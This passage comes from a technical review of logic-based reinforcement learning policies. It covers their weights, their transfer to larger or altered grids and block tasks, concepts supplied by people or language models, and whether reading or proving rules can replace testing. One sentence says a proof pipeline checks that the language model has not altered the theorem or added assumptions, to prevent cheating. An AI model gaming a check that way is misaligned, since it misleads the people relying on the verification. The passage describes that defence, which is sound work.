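where vⱼ is the trainable number of candidate j, and the maximum and minimum are over all the candidates for one action. (As printed, the formula gives the highest weight to the smallest number. This does no harm, because training can lower a number as easily as raise it.)

Beretta and colleagues acknowledge two side effects of the change. The formula divides by zero if an action has only one candidate. Also, every action has one rule with a weight of 1 and another with a weight of 0, whether or not the agent needs that action.

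Moving left is never useful on the cliff-walking route, but the formula still forces some rule for left to have full weight. In the best run it was

1.0 left() ← current(X,Y), succ(Y,Z), zero(Y)

This applies in the bottom row, which includes the starting square. Up also has a weight of 1 there, so the agent bumps into the left-hand wall once on average before it sets off, and loses 0.02. It loses about another 0.02 to a similar tie between right and down at the far edge. Subtracting both from the optimum of 0.88 gives 0.84, and Beretta and colleagues measured 0.844. The forced rule therefore explains about half of the shortfall in the best run.

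### Did the rules still transfer?

Beretta and colleagues trained the system five times on each cliff-walking task and tested every resulting policy for 100 episodes in each of Jiang and Luo's altered environments.

| Environment | Templates, no wind | State-driven, no wind | State-driven, wind |
|---|---|---|---|
| training | 0.862 | 0.674 ± 0.292 | -0.808 ± 0.341 |
| start top left | 0.749 | 0.652 ± 0.200 | -0.536 ± 0.480 |
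| start top right | 0.809 | 0.781 ± 0.038 | -0.290 ± 0.548 |
| start centre | 0.859 | 0.775 ± 0.198 | -0.350 ± 0.430 |
| 6 by 6 grid | 0.841 | 0.631 ± 0.381 | -0.991 ± 0.093 |
| 7 by 7 grid | 0.824 | 0.520 ± 0.514 | -1.012 ± 0.047 |

The averages without wind include one run, out of five, that got stuck early with a poor strategy and returned only 0.154 in training. If the other four scored about the same as each other, they must have averaged 0.80, and the standard deviation across all five would be 0.29, which matches the table. The same calculation suggests that the four good runs averaged about 0.80 on the 6 by 6 grid and 0.75 on the 7 by 7 grid, while the poor run fell to about -0.05 and -0.40 respectively.

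The rules from the poor run show why the agent did worse on a larger grid. In the middle columns, the rules for moving left and right both had a weight of 1 under the same conditions, so the agent wandered back and forth, and a wider grid has more of these columns. On one square just above the cliff, another rule sometimes sent the agent down.

When training went well, the rules transferred to larger grids without any templates. This suggests that transfer in cliff-walking does not require templates. But both systems still received the new last number, so the comparison does not show how much the background facts contributed.

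In the windy version, the agent failed to learn a good strategy in every run. Beretta and colleagues blame the automatically generated rules, which lack the careful design of Jiang and Luo's templates. The candidate rules can't distinguish between the middle rows, except on the diagonal, so no rule can make the agent climb to the third row and cross there. But they could still express a safer route along the top row, so the search must have failed too. Beretta and colleagues report that the agent learned very slowly and always got stuck.

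The system could not finish training on the block tasks. Every column of blocks stands on the floor, so the constant `floor` links all the atoms of a state into one group. The candidates then become long descriptions of whole arrangements, and there are too many to process.

Beretta and colleagues suggest that the rules can be used in environments "sufficiently similar to the training environment", but describe the method as "not yet sufficiently effective".

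### A hand-written predicate for piles

Later in 2023, the same researchers, Beretta, Monica and Bergenti, got the block tasks to work by adding a concept themselves. *Capturing a Recursive Pattern in Neural-Symbolic Reinforcement Learning* defines a predicate called pile, which is true of X and Y if X rests on a block that either rests on Y or itself forms a pile with Y. Y can be the floor, so one predicate covers any column of two or more blocks.

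Before building the rules, the program replaces each chain of `on` atoms with a single `pile` atom, so a column of three blocks and a column of six have the same description. `pile` is much the same concept as `above`, which Driessens and colleagues had to supply to their decision trees years earlier. The program cannot discover the chain pattern or write the definition of `pile` itself.

With this addition, the system learned all three block tasks. In UNSTACK it transferred nearly as well as the template system, with a return of 0.835 on seven blocks compared with the template system's 0.868. In STACK its return started at 0.896, close to the template system's 0.910, but fell to 0.508 on seven blocks, where the template system scored 0.828.

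Beretta and colleagues attribute the fall in STACK to the starting state, for which the system found no general rule, so the agent needs random moves to build the first pile. This is unlikely to be the full explanation, because Jiang and Luo's rules have the same gap, and a random move is more likely to start a pile when more blocks are on the floor. With four blocks, 12 of the 25 possible moves start a pile, compared with 42 of 64 with seven blocks.

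A more likely cause is that the rules describe four-block states in too much detail. One rule for ON has ten atoms in its body and requires four blocks to be on the floor. Beretta and colleagues warn that it could not be used with only three blocks, which is true if different variables must stand for different blocks. ON was also the weakest task, with a training return of 0.816. The tests with five or more blocks never finished because the computation grew too large for the software.

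Jiang and Luo's templates allow only two atoms per rule body, so a ten-atom rule is impossible. The contrast supports Evans and Grefenstette's view that a restrictive language produces general rules, but it also supports the sceptics, because people chose the restriction. The two systems also differ in other ways, including how they calculate weights, so the size of the restriction's effect is uncertain.

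In the follow-up, the definition of pile refers to itself, so a taller pile takes more rounds of deduction to recognise. Beretta and colleagues raised the number of rounds from four in training to seven in testing. As with last(5), a person changed part of the system outside the learned rules to suit the new environment.

### Fewer limits on rules, more supplied concepts

People can also relax the form of the rules and put more effort into the predicates. Payani and Fekri (2020), in *Incorporating Relational Background Knowledge into Reinforcement Learning via Differentiable Inductive Logic Programming*, removed the limit of two atoms per body. Their system gives every possible atom a trainable weight mᵢ between 0 and 1 and calculates the truth of the body as

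∏ᵢ ( 1 − mᵢ(1 − xᵢ) )

where xᵢ is the truth value of atom i. An atom with a weight of 0 contributes a factor of 1, so it has no effect. An atom with a weight of 1 contributes its own truth value, so if it is false the whole body is false. Training can therefore settle on a body of any length. A similar formula combines several bodies with "or".

Payani and Fekri's system also learns part of the state encoder. In a task about stacking boxes, a neural network learns to read each box's horizontal and vertical position from an image. They chose positions because it is hard to learn a relation such as *on* directly from images, even with labels. They wrote the rules that turn positions into *on*, *above* and *isCovered*. They also set the number of rules and the types of variables, and penalised the network if it did not place the floor at height 0.

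With five boxes, their agent learned the task in about 20,000 episodes, while a neural agent took more than 130,000. The final rules for choosing a move were

```
move(X,Y) ← movable(X,Y), not lower(X,Y)
move(X,Y) ← movable(X,Y), isBlue(Y)
```

Payani and Fekri wrote the definition of movable. It holds if X and Y are different and uncovered, X is not the floor, and X is not already on Y. This covers most of what makes a move legal. The agent had to learn which legal moves to make. The second rule, for instance, moves a box onto the blue one at the bottom of the stack.

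In another experiment, Payani and Fekri measured the value of a single supplied predicate, isItem, which was true of any square that contained something other than the agent. The agent had to collect keys and open locked boxes on a 12 by 12 grid. It learned four times faster when every rule had to include isItem than when the predicate was optional. Nothing else changed, so the speedup can be attributed to that requirement. But the experiment measured learning speed in the training environment, and a predicate that speeds up training does not necessarily improve transfer.

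Hazra and De Raedt use background knowledge more modestly in DERRL, to keep redundant conditions out of the rules. For example, if X is less than Y and Y is less than Z, then X must be less than Z, so a rule doesn't need all three conditions. The user can state this as an axiom, and training then penalises rules that list all three. The axiom doesn't specify how the agent should act.

### Concepts from a language model

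Even a simple relation such as "left of" can need a different definition in each environment. In the Atari game Kangaroo, being to the left of a ladder is useful only if the player is on the same platform. In Seaquest, a diver can count as being to the left at any depth. In Skiing, the player has to compare its position with flags further down the slope. Earlier systems needed a person to write each of these definitions.

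*GRAIL* replaces the person with a language model and further training. The language model writes a short program for each predicate, which takes the distance between two objects and returns a truth value between 0 and 1. A small neural network then learns its own version of the predicate while the agent plays. The training objective is

L = L_policy + (1 − γ · t/T) · c · L_align

L_policy is the usual loss for learning from reward. L_align measures how far the learned predicates differ from the language model's, averaged over a 49 by 49 grid of relative positions. The number c sets the strength of the language model's influence. The factor in brackets reduces that influence as step t approaches the final step T, and if γ is 1, the influence reaches zero at the end.

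The method uses a language model because reward alone cannot ensure that a name has the right meaning. An agent could swap the names "left" and "right" throughout its rules and play equally well. This is a version of the reasoning shortcuts that Marconato and colleagues describe.

The researchers first trained the predicates on simplified games without enemies, using only the logic policy and rewarding only major achievements such as reaching the joey. The table shows average scores over three training runs. Where there are two figures, the first is for GPT-4o and the second for Claude Sonnet 4.

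| Source of the predicates | Kangaroo | Seaquest | Skiing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (neural PPO agent) | 1,045 | 453 | -5,492 |
| People | 3,683 | 983 | not reported |
| Language model, unchanged | 1,112 / 910 | 783 / 559 | -5,171 / -5,388 |
| Learned from reward only | 1,280 | 953 | -5,086 |
| *GRAIL* | 3,540 / 3,625 | 874 / 981 | -5,253 / -5,021 |

How much the language model helped varied greatly between games. In Kangaroo, neither its definitions nor reward was enough alone, but together they nearly matched the human experts. In Seaquest, reward alone scored 953, and adding GPT-4o's definitions lowered the score to 874. Both language models are well behind the best models of late 2026, so newer ones might write definitions that need less correction.

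*GRAIL* learns what its predicates mean, but the predicates themselves are given in advance. A language model also wrote the logic rules, whose weights stayed fixed in this first stage. Another program read the objects' positions from the game's memory. The researchers acknowledge all of these as outside inputs. They also picked the best of several values of c for each game.

They moved the learned predicates from the simplified games to the full ones, but trained from scratch both the neural part of the agent and the component that combines it with the rules. This shows whether the predicates can be reused, but not whether a policy transfers. They did not test finished agents on altered games.

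The results in the full games were mixed. *GRAIL* reports the score and how often the agent achieved the main goal, which is to reach the joey in Kangaroo and to rescue six divers in Seaquest.

| Agent | Kangaroo score | Goals per episode | Seaquest score | Goals per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural PPO | 2,589 | 0.65 | 2,216 | 0.00 |
| Hand-written predicates | 5,925 | 3.48 | 4,706 | 0.00 |
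| *GRAIL*, GPT-4o | 4,993 | 0.66 | 334 | 1.05 |
| *GRAIL*, Claude | 8,155 | 0.79 | 868 | 0.87 |

In the simplified Kangaroo, agents with learned predicates reached the joey as often as agents with hand-written ones. In the full game they reached it less than a quarter as often, although the Claude version had the highest score. In Seaquest, only the agents with learned predicates completed any rescues, but their scores were far lower. Predicates that work equally well in one version of a game can evidently lead to very different behaviour in another.

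In some runs, learned predicates were also wrong. The predicate for being left of a ladder was true near a ladder on a different platform, and the predicate for being on a ladder was biased towards the top platform, where the largest reward is. According to the researchers, this typically happened when c was too low.

### Every learner needs a bias

It would be unfair to reject learned rules because people shaped them, since every learner needs an inductive bias. This bias is whatever makes a learner prefer one general conclusion over another that fits its experience equally well. Jiang and Luo acknowledge this and argue that a bias suited to the problem improves generalisation, and that first-order logic provides a good one for making decisions.

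Cliff-walking shows why a bias is unavoidable. On the 5 by 5 grid, "go down in column 4" and "go down in the last column" produce the same action on every square. Training on that grid can't show which rule is better, so a preference for the second must come from something other than that training. Neural networks have biases too. People design convolutional networks to treat a pattern the same way wherever it appears in an image, and Neural Logic Machines to treat all objects alike.

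The more important question is whether the bias suits a whole family of environments or only the tests the experimenter had in mind. Variables and short rules are useful in many tasks. The fact last(4) is more specific. It is natural to include in a description of a grid, but it is also exactly what the agent needs when the grid grows.

A small change to the 2019 experiment would show how much this contributes. The experimenter could add a predicate is4, which is true only of the number 4, and keep everything else the same. Two candidates for the same rule would then earn identical returns in training:

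```
down() ← current(X,Y), last(X)
down() ← current(X,Y), is4(X)
```

Jiang and Luo's results suggest that training may not settle on either last or is4. Their two rules for down were also equivalent, and they ended training with weights of 0.561 and 0.411. If last and is4 ended up with those weights, the agent on a 6 by 6 grid would step into the cliff at column 4 about 29% of the time. In other runs, is4 might get nearly all the weight, and the agent would then hardly ever reach the goal.

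A fuller study would ask several people to write the encoder, facts and templates for a training environment without telling them how the tests will differ. Researchers would train a rule learner on each version, along with a neural network that receives the same atoms, and then remove one supplied item at a time. Payani and Fekri's test of isItem and *GRAIL*'s comparison with reward-only predicates already work in this way, but they measure performance in training, whereas this study would also need to test in altered environments. If removing an item left the training return unchanged but lowered the test return, that item would supply generality that the agent had not learned from reward. Replacing last with is4 would almost certainly have this effect.

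## Whether reading the rules can replace testing them

A reader can tell that a rule about column 4 will go wrong on a wider grid without running the agent. Jiang and Luo give this kind of checking as one reason to want readable policies, because people could find out whether a system is safe before they rely on it. If people could always predict transfer by reading the rules, the small number of tests and training runs would matter much less. The cliff-walking rules are a good case to try because they are short and come with weights and measured returns.

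### Predicting the cliff-walking returns by hand

What follows is a hand estimate from the published weights, not a calculation by Jiang and Luo.

The one visible flaw in the rules is that right still applies in the last column, where it competes with down. Right has a value of 0.990. The two rules for down are candidates for the same template, so their values add up. One of them depends on the invented predicate pred, which has a value of 0.988 in the agent's column:

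down = 0.561 × 0.988 + 0.411 = 0.965

The values of right and down add up to more than 1, so the decoder divides each by the total. The agent moves down with probability 0.965 / (0.965 + 0.990) = 0.494 and otherwise wastes a step at the wall, so each downward step takes about 2.03 tries. Everywhere else on the route only one rule applies, and the estimate treats that move as certain. If the route needs m moves up or right and d moves down, then

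return ≈ 1 - 0.02 × (m + 2.03 d)

| Environment | Up or right | Down | Estimate | Measured | Optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| training | 5 | 1 | 0.86 | 0.862 | 0.880 |
| start top left | 4 | 4 | 0.76 | 0.749 | 0.840 |
| start top right | 0 | 4 | 0.84 | 0.809 | 0.920 |
| start centre | 2 | 2 | 0.88 | 0.859 | 0.920 |
| 6 by 6 grid | 6 | 1 | 0.84 | 0.841 | 0.860 |
| 7 by 7 grid | 7 | 1 | 0.82 | 0.824 | 0.840 |

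The estimate is very accurate in training and on the larger grids, but up to 0.03 too high from the new starts. Each downward step loses about 0.02 more than it should. The larger grids barely test this flaw because they still require only one downward step, while the new starts require two or four.

The formula also applies to tests that Jiang and Luo did not run. For example, an agent starting in the top left corner of the 7 by 7 grid should earn about 0.64, compared with an optimum of 0.76.

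### What the printed rules leave out

The errors from the new starts are too large to be chance, since the sampling error of each 500-episode average is only about 0.003. Two of the measured returns are also hard to reconcile with the printed rules. An agent that follows the rules from the top left corner moves along the top row to the top right corner, which is four moves away. The return from the top left should therefore be at least 0.08 lower than the return from the top right, but the measured difference is 0.06. Either the agent sometimes leaves the top row early, which the printed rules hardly ever allow, or one of the figures is wrong.

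The estimate also ignores falls. On the three squares just above the cliff, moving right has a value of 0.990, and the decoder shares the remaining 0.010 equally among the four actions, so the agent should step down into the cliff with probability 0.0025 on each square. On the starting square, a step to the right is also fatal and should have a probability of 0.0045 by the same arithmetic. In total, the agent should fall in about 1.2% of episodes, or six in 500. But a single fall would have raised the standard deviation of the training return to about 0.09, and the reported figure is 0.026, so the agent cannot have fallen.

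Leaving out the falls therefore improved the estimate, but the reason cannot be found in the printed rules. The most likely explanation for both discrepancies is the many candidate rules with low weights. Jiang and Luo do not print these rules, and write that they "basically will never be activated". But their combined weight is not always small. The printed rule for moving left has a weight of 0.653, so unprinted rules hold more than a third of the weight for that action.

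### A gap in the stacking rules

The STACK rules move a block that stands on the floor with nothing on it onto a column of at least two blocks. One of the 2019 tests starts from ((a,b),(d,c)), where b stands on a and c stands on d. Both columns are tall enough to build on, but a and d, the only blocks on the floor, each have a block on top. The rules therefore derive no move, and the agent acts at random. Jiang and Luo acknowledge this gap.

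The rules can also be used to estimate how many actions the gap adds. Only four of the 25 possible moves are legal in this state, since b and c can each go to the floor or onto the other. The agent should need about six random actions to make a legal move and about two more to finish, and these eight actions would give a return of 0.84. The measured return was 0.897, or about five actions, where two would have been enough. Reading the rules therefore reveals the gap but predicts about twice as many extra actions as the agent took, six instead of three. Unprinted rules are again the most likely reason.

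A reader can also work out that the gap would do most harm in a state such as six blocks standing in two columns of three. If a random move puts a top block on the floor, the rules immediately move it onto either column with equal probability, so half the time it goes back where it came from. The agent can merge the columns only if random moves happen to empty one of them, and only four of the 49 possible actions are legal. Under the printed rules, merging the columns takes on average more than the 50 actions allowed in an episode, although three moves would be enough. Many episodes would fail unless the unprinted rules helped a great deal.

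Jiang and Luo tested STACK with up to seven blocks, but every block started on the floor in the tests with more than four. The return of 0.828 with seven blocks therefore does not reveal the trouble with six, whereas reading the rules reveals it in a few minutes. The best use of readable rules seems to be deciding which tests to run. They are very good for that, but a mediocre substitute for running the tests.

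### Rules that read better than they work

Despite some redundancy, the 2019 rules are about as easy to read as learned rules get. Other learned policies are much longer. *Learning General Policies From Examples* reports one for Sokoban, with a single box on a 7 by 7 grid, that has 50 rules over 15 features (properties or counts that the rules can test). It solves the eight training puzzles, but the paper calls it highly overfitted. A short policy can also fail to transfer. For Childsnack, a planning task about serving sandwiches, the same method learned eight rules that solved all ten training problems but only 41.7% of 120 larger ones.

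A rule can also sound right in English and still be wrong. Francès, Bonet and Geffner (2021), in *Learning General Policies from Small Examples Without Supervision*, give an example in which a truck has to fetch a package from somewhere on a grid and take it to a target square. One tempting rule is

```
not carrying, distance to package > 0   ↦   distance to package decreases
```

The conditions are to the left of the arrow, and the change that the next action must bring about is to the right. In English, the rule is "if you are away from the package, get closer". In this notation, though, any feature that the right-hand side does not mention must stay the same. The policy also has a feature for the distance to the target, which driving towards the package usually changes. The rule therefore usually forbids driving towards the package, even though it sounds sensible in English. A correct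 rule would have to allow any effect on the distance to the target.

Predicate names cause similar trouble. In their warehouse study, Veronese and colleagues give a rule that moves an agent forward when it carries nothing and a requested shelf is at most one square to the north. They describe rules like this as readable and apparently meaningful. But the agent can turn, and none of the predicates indicates which way it is facing. The rule therefore makes sense only if "north" means "straight ahead", which the name does not suggest. Another rule makes the agent load when a requested shelf is at distance 0 to the east and to the south. This appears to be the agent's own square, but the accompanying explanation puts the agent one square below the shelf.

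These rules also accounted for less than a third of the agent's actions, whereas Jiang and Luo's printed rules make up most of the policy. When rules only summarise a neural network, a prediction based on them may not hold for the network itself.

Finally, the hand estimate for cliff-walking relied on knowing that the grid has no wind. Someone with only the rules could not have told this grid from the windy one.

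### Proving that a policy always works

A proof would be better than reading or testing, because it could cover infinitely many environments. Researchers in automated planning have worked on such proofs for years. In planning, unlike in reinforcement learning, the program receives a full description of what each action requires and what it changes. A general policy must solve a class of problems that share these actions but differ in their objects, starting states and goals.

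*Learning General Policies From Examples* states exactly when a policy does so. It must meet three conditions in every problem of the class:

- It is closed, meaning that it offers a move in every state it reaches from which the goal is still achievable.
- It is safe, meaning that it never reaches a state from which the goal is out of reach.
- It is acyclic, meaning that it cannot go on forever.

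Without their weights, the 2019 rules break two of these conditions. The stacking rules are not closed, because they offer no move from ((a,b),(d,c)). The cliff-walking rules are not acyclic, because they allow the agent to push against the right-hand wall forever. In practice, random choices get the agent out of both situations, but the agent takes more steps.

A small example shows how a proof can go. A gripper has to clear a particular block, the target, by removing whatever is above it. Let n be the number of blocks above the target. Two rules are enough:

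```
not holding, n > 0   ↦   holding, n decreases
holding              ↦   not holding
```

The first rule lowers n every time, and the second must leave it unchanged, so the gripper can pick up only finitely many blocks. It also has to pick one up between any two releases, so the policy must stop. This part of the proof depends only on the form of the rules, so it holds even if the names "holding" and n are misleading. If the second rule allowed any effect on n, the gripper could pick up the same block and put it back forever.

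The rest of the proof does depend on meaning, because someone has to show that the gripper can always pick up the top block and can always put a block down without adding to the pile above the target. According to *General Policies, Serializations, and Planning Width* (2020), a policy that is certain to stop solves the class if it is also closed.

Even two rules are easy to get wrong. In Francès and colleagues' version, the second rule also requires n to be above 0. They say the goal includes an empty gripper and that the policy can be shown to solve every instance. But once the gripper lifts the last block, n is 0 and neither rule makes it put the block down. The 2025 version above drops the condition.

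### Letting a computer check the proof

A computer would catch such a slip, but automating these proofs is difficult. *Automatic Verification of Sound Abstractions for Generalized Planning* (2022) describes how to hand part of the work to a theorem prover, using the block-clearing task as an example. *An Automatic Sound and Complete Abstraction Method for Generalized Planning* (2025) explains that if numerical features can change only by exactly one at a time, no algorithm can decide for every policy whether it stops. This is because such policies can imitate arbitrary computer programs. A proof may still exist for a particular policy, but a person or program has to find it.

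Language models can now find many proofs that a planning program always works. In *Provably Complete Generalized Planning with LLMs*, Stein, Jain and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5.6-Sol to write both the programs and the proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. The theorem for each task is that, for every valid starting state and goal, the program returns a list of actions that the agent can carry out and that achieves the goal. To prevent cheating, the system checks that the model has not altered the theorem or relied on extra assumptions.

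The model found proofs for 12 of 13 standard tasks, including a version of the blocks world. The whole process took between 9 and 54 minutes per task. Earlier automatic proofs had covered only simple cases, such as clearing one block or delivering packages with a single vehicle. The model found no proof for the remaining task, Transport, although its program solved every problem in two test sets, so a missing proof is not evidence that a policy fails.

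The proofs need a good deal of information from people. In one task, Spanner, a man walks along a one-way path from a shed to a gate, collecting spanners to tighten nuts at the gate. Each spanner works only once. Besides fully describing the actions, Stein and colleagues had to specify that valid problems have at least as many spanners as nuts, a path that never loops back, and nuts that all start loose. They also supplied facts that remain true throughout, such as that every nut is either loose or tightened. Without the condition on the number of spanners, the theorem would be false, because some problems would have no solution.

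This requirement addresses one complaint about transfer tests, because the specification defines precisely which environments count as similar before anyone knows where the policy works. But a language model wrote the programs after receiving the rules of each task and a strategy for solving it, so they are not policies that an agent learned from reward.

### What a proof would say about the 2019 rules

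A short proof could show that the cliff-walking rules work on grids of every size, whereas the published tests covered two sizes. Without their weights, the rules send the agent right until it reaches the last column, and down only in that column, whose bottom square is the goal. The agent therefore never enters the cliff, as long as the background facts give the correct last column. The proof would also have to assume that the agent does not choose to move into the wall every time.

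The trained agent follows the weighted rules, though, so the proof would not apply to it. Taken at face value, the weights give the agent a 0.25% chance of falling on each square above the cliff. On a grid 100 squares wide, with enough time to cross it, the agent would fall in about 22% of episodes. The measured returns suggest that the true risk is lower, but finding out how much lower would require a longer test or the complete set of weights.

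The proof would also not show how high the return is, because the theorem that Stein and colleagues prove sets no limit on the number of actions. An agent that wastes half its downward moves at the wall still reaches the goal, but from the top right corner, that flaw accounts for most of the 0.111 by which the agent's return fell short of the optimum.

Most importantly, the proof would hold only for the environment it describes. Francès and colleagues make the same point about model-based planning methods, whose conclusions are correct provided that the model is. This condition is easy to meet in toy worlds, because the experimenter wrote the simulator and can copy its rules into the proof. For a robot or an unfamiliar game, someone would first have to run tests to find out how the new environment behaves and to check that the state encoder still produces the right atoms there.
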